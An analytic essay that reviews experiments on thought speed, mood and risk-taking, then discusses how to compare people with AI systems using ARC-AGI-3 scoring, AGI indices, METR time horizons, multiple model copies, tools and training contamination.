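The fast group felt faster and happier every time. In the first experiment, students had ten minutes to think of ways to earn a year's college tuition in one summer. Those told to let their minds race wrote down 15.6 ideas on average, compared with 6.8 in the other group. Two raters judged the fast group's ideas less creative, at 2.37 out of 5 compared with 2.64. The difference was about as large for the first seven ideas, so it wasn't caused by students running out of good ideas toward the end.

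Whether the fast group did worse depends on how one scores a list of ideas. Its members called 44 percent of their own ideas good, compared with 57 percent for the other students. But they also had more ideas, and multiplying these shares by the average number of ideas gives roughly seven good ideas per student in the fast group and four per student among the others. Someone who has time to choose the best idea might prefer the longer list, while someone who has to act on the first idea that comes to mind would prefer the shorter one.

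The instructions differed in more than speed. The experimenter told the fast group not to worry about whether their ideas were good, and told the other group to evaluate each idea before writing it down. People may enjoy a task more when they do not have to criticize themselves, regardless of how fast they think.

Most of the other experiments have similar problems. Students who read 63 ideas encountered nine times as many new thoughts as those who read seven. Students who watched the comedy at eight times normal speed saw the whole episode, while the others saw a single scene. Pronin and colleagues point out that the comparison group in the third experiment may even have thought faster, because its members had to come up with new ideas instead of repeating what they had heard.

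The last experiment is the most convincing, because both groups read the same dull account of a student's day and rated their mood before and after. Positive mood rose from 3.63 to 4.59 in the fast group and fell from 4.28 to 3.70 in the slow group. But the text took about two and a half minutes to appear at the fast pace and nearly fifteen at the slow one, so the slow readers may have been bored. Boredom cannot explain why the fast readers' mood improved, but finishing a quick and unusual task might.

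### Why might fast thinking feel good?

One possible reason is that people notice their thoughts are moving quickly and conclude that they are happy. In an earlier study by Pronin and Jacobs, people who read about a student with fast thoughts expected that student to be in a better mood. In all six experiments, people who felt they were thinking faster tended to report a better mood. But felt speed statistically accounted for only part of the difference in mood between the groups, and in some experiments even that result was uncertain.

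Another possible reason is that a rapid series of new thoughts triggers more dopamine, a chemical that brain cells release in response to new or rewarding things. None of the six experiments measured dopamine, so this is a guess.

The last experiment gave evidence against ease as a cause of the better mood, even though people tend to like things they can take in without effort. Mood did not improve more in people who found the reading easier, and the fast readers found it slightly harder on average than the slow readers, though the difference was not significant. Pronin's later review, *When the Mind Races*, also rejects ease as the explanation. It proposes that fast thinking is a signal to act, and that good mood, confidence and a taste for risk all prepare a person for action.

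Pronin and her colleagues started from mania, a psychiatric condition that often combines racing thoughts with elation, grand plans and speech that is hard to interrupt. Milder versions of these symptoms appeared in their experiments. When the experimenter signaled that time was up, 71 percent of the students who had read 63 ideas kept talking, compared with 39 percent of those who had read seven. Patients with mania often name racing thoughts and disturbed sleep among the first signs of an episode, so fast thinking might sometimes help to cause the elation as well as result from it, although a few minutes of quick reading is very different from mania.

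*Thought Acceleration Boosts Positive Mood* (Pronin, Friedman-Wheeler and Yang, 2014) found that fast reading also lifted the mood of people with mild to moderate symptoms of depression. But the effect may not last long, according to Scientific American's *Rapid Thinking Makes People Happy*.

### Speed, variety and replication

In *Thought Speed, Mood, and the Experience of Mental Motion*, Pronin and Jacobs propose that mood depends on both how fast people think and whether their thoughts range widely or keep returning to the same theme. On their theory, fast and varied thinking produces elation, while fast and repetitive thinking produces anxiety, as when someone cannot stop worrying about an exam. Slow, repetitive thinking produces dejection.

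Rosser and Wright tested this theory on a larger group in *The Impact of Thought Speed and Variability on Psychological State*. Their participants read either 63 different neutral statements or the same three statements 21 times each, at a fast or slow pace. Speed and variety each increased symptoms of mania, such as feeling restless or impulsive. People also felt worse when the text was slow. But speed did not increase anxiety, even when the statements were repetitive. Combining speed and variety had no effect beyond what each did alone.

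This is useful support from researchers outside Pronin's group, but it has weaknesses. Rosser and Wright kept only 263 of the 603 people in the original data, excluding those who did not finish or who took too little or too much time. The slow version also lasted several times as long as the fast one, so boredom could again explain part of the difference in mood.

A related paper, *The effect of mental progression on mood* (Mason and Bar, 2012), reported that people feel better when their thoughts move forward from one idea to another than when they circle around one topic. A 2019 replication found no sign of this effect. That failure to replicate doesn't directly count against the results for speed, but it is a reason to be cautious about small experiments on how the flow of thought affects mood.

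### Fast thinking and risk

Fast reading also changes what people do. In *Fast Thought Speed Induces Risk Taking*, Jesse Chandler and Pronin had people read trivia aloud at a fast or slow pace and then inflate balloons on a screen. Each pump added five cents to a bank but made the balloon more likely to burst. If it burst, they lost the money. The fast readers pumped more and burst more balloons, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Think Fast! Take Risks!*, and earned the least money, according to its article *Think Fast to Stay 'Up'*.

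In a second experiment, people watched scenes of waterfalls, iguanas and city streets. The more quickly the film cut from one shot to the next, the more likely viewers were to say they would do something risky in the next six months, such as having unprotected sex or leaving work until the last minute. This experiment measured only intentions, but the balloon task involved real money.

### Would a faster copy feel elated?

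No experiment has tested a uniform speed-up of a whole mind, so we can only infer whether the copy would feel fast. It probably would not. People presumably notice that their thoughts are racing by comparing them with their usual pace, or with speech and clocks, for example. The copy's sense of time speeds up too, so its thoughts would seem to arrive at their usual pace. Dopamine and ease of processing also give no reason to expect elation, because the copy has the same number of new thoughts per moment of subjective time and finds each as easy as before.

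The experiments also varied how quickly words or pictures reached people, rather than how fast their brains ran. A faster copy watching the ordinary world is in the opposite position, because everything reaches it more slowly by its own clock. In the last of the six experiments, letters appeared every 40 milliseconds at the fast pace and every 170 milliseconds at the slow one. To a mind running a little over four times faster than normal, the fast text would seem to appear at about the slow pace. At 10,000 times normal speed, each letter of the fast text would seem to take nearly seven minutes.

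The findings therefore suggest a lower mood instead of elation, if they apply to such a mind at all. A world that seems almost frozen could be boring, and waiting what feels like hours for a friend to finish a sentence could be lonely. The copy might avoid boredom and loneliness by reading stored books at its own pace and talking with other fast minds, or by living in a simulated town that runs as fast as it does.

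However, the copy would know it was fast, since it could see how slowly everyone else moved. If people feel happy partly because they believe their thoughts are racing, this knowledge might cheer it up. The third of the six experiments gives this idea some support, because the happier group may not have been thinking faster.

### When mood changes along with speed

If speeding up a person also made them elated, comparing the sped-up copy with the original would not show the effect of speed alone. A copy in the same mood as the original would reach the same answer faster, but an elated copy might reach a different answer because it is more confident or stops checking its work sooner. Giving the original more time would not produce that different answer.

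In a simplified version of the balloon game, the change could raise or lower a score. The balloon is equally likely to burst on any pump from the first to the twentieth, and each successful pump is worth five cents. Someone who stops after ten pumps keeps 50 cents half of the time, for an average of 25 cents. Stopping after five or after fifteen gives an average of 18.75 cents. If elation adds five pumps, a player who used to stop after five earns more on average and one who used to stop after ten earns less, though neither has become better or worse at working out the odds.

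If a stimulant or a fast reading task changes a person's test score, the cause could be faster thinking, greater effort, a better mood or a greater willingness to guess. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by measuring mood and effort separately, and by using tests on which guessing earns no more, on average, than leaving an answer blank. Researchers comparing a person with a faster copy would likewise have to check that the two matched in mood and appetite for risk before attributing any difference in their decisions to speed.

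## People and current AI systems: what the measurements show

A faster copy of a person would share that person's strengths and weaknesses, but current AI systems have very different ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model discussed in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open since the 1970s. Yet in July 2026 it scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that people can often finish in a few minutes.

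### Where each side leads

AI systems are now very strong in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's September 2026 model scored 98 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a collection of research-grade problems. In medicine, Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports that the company's MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases, compared with 36 percent for physicians who had reference materials.

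People still do better than AI models at judging research. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. Guessing would give 50 percent, and with 92 pairs the margin of error is about ten points either way, so even the best model may have done little better than chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it.

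People also did better in a test by the research group Epoch AI, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). The models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent.

Neither people nor AI systems do better in every comparison, and "people" means a different group in each. On the cycle double cover conjecture, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded after every mathematician who tried had failed for decades. MAI-DxO was compared with individual general physicians on cases that might each suit a different specialist. In Epoch AI's test, the models had to match researchers who had already found a good method, something most engineers never do. The puzzle games compare models with ordinary members of the public.

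### One test, two setups

The games in ARC-AGI-3 show a grid of colored squares and give the player a few keys, and sometimes a cursor, but no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, scores an AI system on each level by dividing the median number of actions taken by people who finished the level by the number the system took. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation then squares the result, so a system that needs twice as many actions as people earns 25 percent for the level. Later levels count more, so in a game with five levels, the last is worth a third of the total and the first a fifteenth.

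This rule can decide which of two systems ranks higher. Suppose one system completes the first four levels of a five-level game as efficiently as people but can't complete the fifth. It scores 10/15, or 67 percent. Another completes all five but takes twice as many actions as people on each, so it scores 25 percent. If ARC Prize counted only completed levels, the second system would lead 100 percent to 80.

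Scores rose quickly during 2026. When the test came out in March, people could solve every game, but every leading model scored below 1 percent. The table gives percentage scores for four models. In the adapted setup, a model uses the memory features its developer built for it.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | |
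| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

The adapted setup began as a complaint from OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the official test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI ran the model again with two settings that kept its reasoning and summarized older material when the record grew too long, and the model's score tripled. In one game where no leading model had gotten past the first level, it completed all six levels. ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup to compare different companies' models fairly.

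ARC Prize now reports both results. It explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that a model in the standard setup can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The foundation thinks a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to pass under those conditions.

The standard setup is reasonable for comparing models with each other, but the adapted one is closer to the conditions of the human players, who could remember what they had been thinking from one move to the next. A person who had to rely on brief notes to remember the last few minutes would probably do badly at these games too.

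Special setups can also contain help from their designers, which is why ARC Prize was wary of them. In its early tests, a handcrafted setup raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another. This concern applies less to the adapted setup, because OpenAI's memory features are not specific to these games and GPT-6 Astra scored its 99.9 percent on games that ARC Prize does not publish.

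In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than people by the test's measure. It took fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. It calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that the model has human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike much of the real world.

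### Attempts at a single score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percent, into one score from 0 to 100 percent. The ten come from a leading theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed by analyzing more than a century of test results. The table shows the paper's scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

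| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 is at least as good as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and better on seven. It therefore dominates GPT-4, and would have the higher total under any weighting in which at least one of those seven counts. Its total, however, depends heavily on the weights. GPT-5 would score 90 percent if only the first four abilities counted and 30 percent if only vision and the three kinds of memory counted.

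Each ability also consists of smaller tasks with their own weights. For example, planning counts for 1 percent of the total, and so does using a mouse to draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds. Few people would consider these equally important to intelligence, but any other weights would also need a justification.

Critics object to adding up the ability scores at all. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that an average lets exceptional performance in one area hide a complete lack of ability in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that cannot retain anything new between sessions should count as generally intelligent, however many points it earns elsewhere. Multiplying the ten scores would meet this objection, but both models would then score zero because neither can store long-term memories, and the result would no longer show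 any of GPT-5's progress.

Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept the criticism. They say other weights could be reasonable and the total score could mislead, so they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. They compare a system that scores 90 percent but has no long-term memory to a person with amnesia.

A score of 100 percent on this scale is defined as the level of a highly proficient adult who has mastered every ability on the list, so many real adults would presumably score lower. No score can exceed 100 percent. A model that knew far more than any person would still get at most 10 points for knowledge, so the scale can show whether a machine matches this ideal adult but not by how much it exceeds that level.

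The Epoch Capabilities Index, by contrast, has no upper limit and no place for people. Epoch AI calculates it from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). Different models have taken different benchmarks, so the index estimates each model's capability, *C*, and each benchmark's difficulty, *D*, at the same time. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. If *a* is 0.2, a model 10 points higher should score 88 percent.

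Epoch AI explains that a model counts as more capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it, so nobody sets the weights by hand. But people choose which benchmarks to include, and a collection with more programming tests would favor models good at programming. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method for comparing models that have never taken the same test, but people still have to choose the benchmarks.

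Epoch AI fixed the scale of its index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Like IQ, the index has no natural zero, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI says that an index value is abstract on its own, and provides charts that convert it into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the size of a point on the index comes from the assumptions of the statistical model, as with IQ. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models of the older type. That is good evidence of faster progress on this scale. But if we replaced every *C* and *D* with e^*C* and e^*D* and adjusted the formula to match, it would predict exactly the same test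 scores, while the steady rise would become exponential growth.

Google DeepMind's March 2026 framework, by Burnell and colleagues, avoids both problems by not producing a total. It doesn't weight its ten faculties, and it represents people as a range of scores instead of one point. It is the most careful of the three proposals, but it was published before the measurements were made, and Google launched it with a public competition to build the tests it needed.

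### Why a factor among models leaves people out

Researchers have also looked for a g factor in AI by treating each model like a person taking a set of tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and the paper found a general factor and a narrower one for knowledge and reading. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling.

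One likely reason for the general factor is model size. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Ilić and Gignac's work as evidence that models' abilities rise together as the computing used to train them increases. The factor may therefore resemble the one that Shalizi found among cars, which roughly measured their size.

Even a perfect factor among models would not tell us where to put people. The table shows invented percentage scores on two tests.

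| | Picture puzzles | Science exam |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 12 | 50 |
| Model 2 | 27 | 73 |
| Model 3 | 50 | 88 |
| Person | 88 | 27 |

Epoch AI's formula reproduces all six of the three models' scores exactly if *a* is 1, the exam has a difficulty of 0, the puzzles have a difficulty of 2, and the models have capabilities of 0, 1 and 2. The person's puzzle score implies a capability of 4, far above the best model, but their exam score implies −1, below the worst. No single capability comes close to fitting both of the person's scores, because the exam is easier than the puzzles for every model but harder for the person.

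*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes a study of people's attempts at 400 puzzles from the first version of ARC. The study found that people and AI systems struggled with different puzzles. In psychologists' terms, such a test lacks measurement invariance between people and AI, so the same total score can reflect different abilities.

Comparing models with each other is easier, but they don't always rank the same way on different tests. ARC Prize lists two models from the fall of 2026 with similar scores on the first two versions of ARC. Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 and 81.7 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 96.5 and 83.9 percent. On ARC-AGI-3, Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55 percent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44 percent, though differences in setup may explain part of that gap.

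In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) conclude from similar disagreements that researchers should measure models' generality instead of trying to measure their intelligence. They imagine three engineers, each building a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One assumes that only handball and badminton matter, so her robot fails at polo. Another tries to give his robot a single "athletic intelligence", but the three games make incompatible demands. The third trains her robot to do well across all three games, without assuming that one trait explains its success.

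This is good advice for building robots, but it doesn't remove the problem of weights. Dhar and colleagues define generality as a model's average performance over a distribution of tasks, which determines how often each task comes up. A robot that is excellent at polo and mediocre at the other games will have a high average if most of the matches are polo. Dhar and colleagues also adopt Hernández-Orallo's measure of generality, which requires a scale of difficulty, but the tasks that are difficult for people can differ from those that are difficult for models.

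### How long each side gets

In 2024 the AI testing organization METR published RE-Bench, which showed that changing the time limit can reverse the ranking of people and AI agents (models that can run code and act on the results). The benchmark has seven research engineering problems, such as making a piece of code run as fast as possible. METR gave them to AI agents and collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts.

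| Total time per problem | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | Best agents scored four times as high as experts |
| 8 hours | Experts scored slightly higher |
| 32 hours | Experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times faster than the experts, which gave them a large head start, but the experts gained more from additional time. The agents would have looked better at research engineering after two hours, but the experts would have looked better by the next day.

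The two-hour result was somewhat unfair to the experts. They expected to work for eight hours, so after two they may still have been reading the code or preparing a solution that would improve their score only later. The 32-hour comparison took the best result from separate, shorter attempts, so it partly compared groups.

"Four times as high" also depends on where the scale starts. METR gave the shared starting code a score of 0 and a strong reference solution a score of 1. For example, if experts reached 0.1 and agents reached 0.4, the agents' score would be four times as high. If the starting code had scored 1 and the reference solution 2, the same results would be 1.1 and 1.4, a ratio of less than 1.3.

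METR later proposed measuring models by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks on which the model succeeds half of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for the best model then available and found that the horizon of the best models had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace, it would have reached about seven hours by December 2026. The best models have improved faster than that and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

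Unlike an index value, a time horizon has a ratio scale, but doubling the horizon does not mean doubling the intelligence. It measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works, and it is shorter if the required success rate is 80 percent instead of 50. It also depends on the type of task. A model that can finish programming work that takes a person a day may still fail at something a child does in a minute.

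The RE-Bench ranking therefore no longer describes what agents can do in eight hours. With more time, people may still have the advantage in open-ended research, where the models in Epoch AI's test fell far short of the human method despite spending thousands of dollars. But that test didn't give people and models the same amount of time, so it can't show whether people would now overtake the models, or how long that would take.

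More reasoning doesn't always help a model either. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard setup, it scored 35.2 percent with no extra reasoning, 17.5 percent at low effort and 62.7 percent at maximum effort. In the adapted setup, which retained the model's earlier reasoning, extra effort made little difference, and it scored at least 96.7 percent at every level.

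Like Legg and Hutter's measure, ARC-AGI-3 counts actions instead of seconds, so a model can reason for as long as its developers are willing to pay, while the human players had about 20 minutes per game.

### One or many

People as a group can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but individuals often fail. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two testers finished it. Most games had about ten testers each. In the 25 games with public results, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten players of one game finished it, while only two of fourteen finished another.

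These figures may understate what people can do. Each player had one attempt at a game and earned an extra $5 for finishing it, so players could earn more by abandoning a hard game for an easier one. On the other hand, ARC Prize deliberately made the public games easier than the hidden ones. Either way, a model that finishes every game has done better than a typical person, even though the human result is also reported as 100 percent.

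A group gets much better results than its individual members if they fail at different things. If each of ten people independently has a 42 percent chance of finishing a game, the chance that at least one of them finishes it is 99.6 percent. Ten copies of a model with the same chance would do equally well only if their failures were also independent. If the model always finishes the same 42 percent of games and never finishes the rest, ten copies will also finish 42 percent.

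Copies of one model have the same training, so they are more likely than ten strangers to share a blind spot. Developers can reduce this problem by having copies try different approaches. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several agents running the same freely available model write and test separate solutions to a puzzle. Another agent then inspects their work and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22 percent on ARC-AGI-2, the version of the test without games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that last year's winning entry in the ARC Prize competition scored 24.03 percent.

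Extra copies of an AI system, like extra time, help most when success is easy to check. A player can see when a game level is complete, and a computer can check a mathematical proof. There is no such test for choosing between two research proposals, so a thousand copies could only vote, and if they all share the same poor judgment, they will vote for the same poor choice.

One could also make a comparison fair by giving both sides the same amount of money instead of counting minds. GPT-6 Astra's run in the adapted setup at high effort cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per attempt plus the $5 bonus, so it could have bought more than twenty human attempts for the same price. By that standard, a group of people was still competitive with the model in September 2026. The next price cut could change this result even if neither side became more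 intelligent.

### Tools and practice

It is often unclear where an AI system ends and its tools begin. In one of ARC Prize's experiments, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize notes that its human players could not run code and had no scratch pad, so it attributes these results to the model and its tools together.

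Frieder's agents scored 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3. As they played, they recorded confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files they could consult later. Frieder credits their performance to many choices in design and training, not to any one component. The score measures the whole system, including the files, and doesn't show how well the agents would do without them.

Tools can also make an ability look stronger than it is. A model without long-term memory can reread a very long record of earlier work, and one that misremembers facts can search for them. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of general ability, because rereading takes too much computation when a job lasts weeks. Their warning about long jobs is fair, but people also write things down and look things up. A test meant to predict what a model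 will accomplish at work should include the tools it would have there, while a test of unaided ability should remove them for both the model and the people it is compared with.

Practice is harder to equalize. The people who tried ARC-AGI-3 had never seen it, but a model may have trained on millions of similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that on the previous version of the test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although its instructions never mentioned ARC or which color each number stood for. The model had probably seen ARC puzzles during training, much as Ayumu had practiced with numerals long before the university students took the touchscreen test.

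This practice should count against the model under Chollet's definition, which rewards learning from little experience, but not under Bostrom's, which considers only performance. ARC-AGI-3 falls between the two because it rewards learning new games in few actions but doesn't subtract anything for what a system learned beforehand. People also bring a lot of experience to the games, including years of handling objects and, for many, playing video games. Nobody has a common unit for comparing this experience with a model's training.
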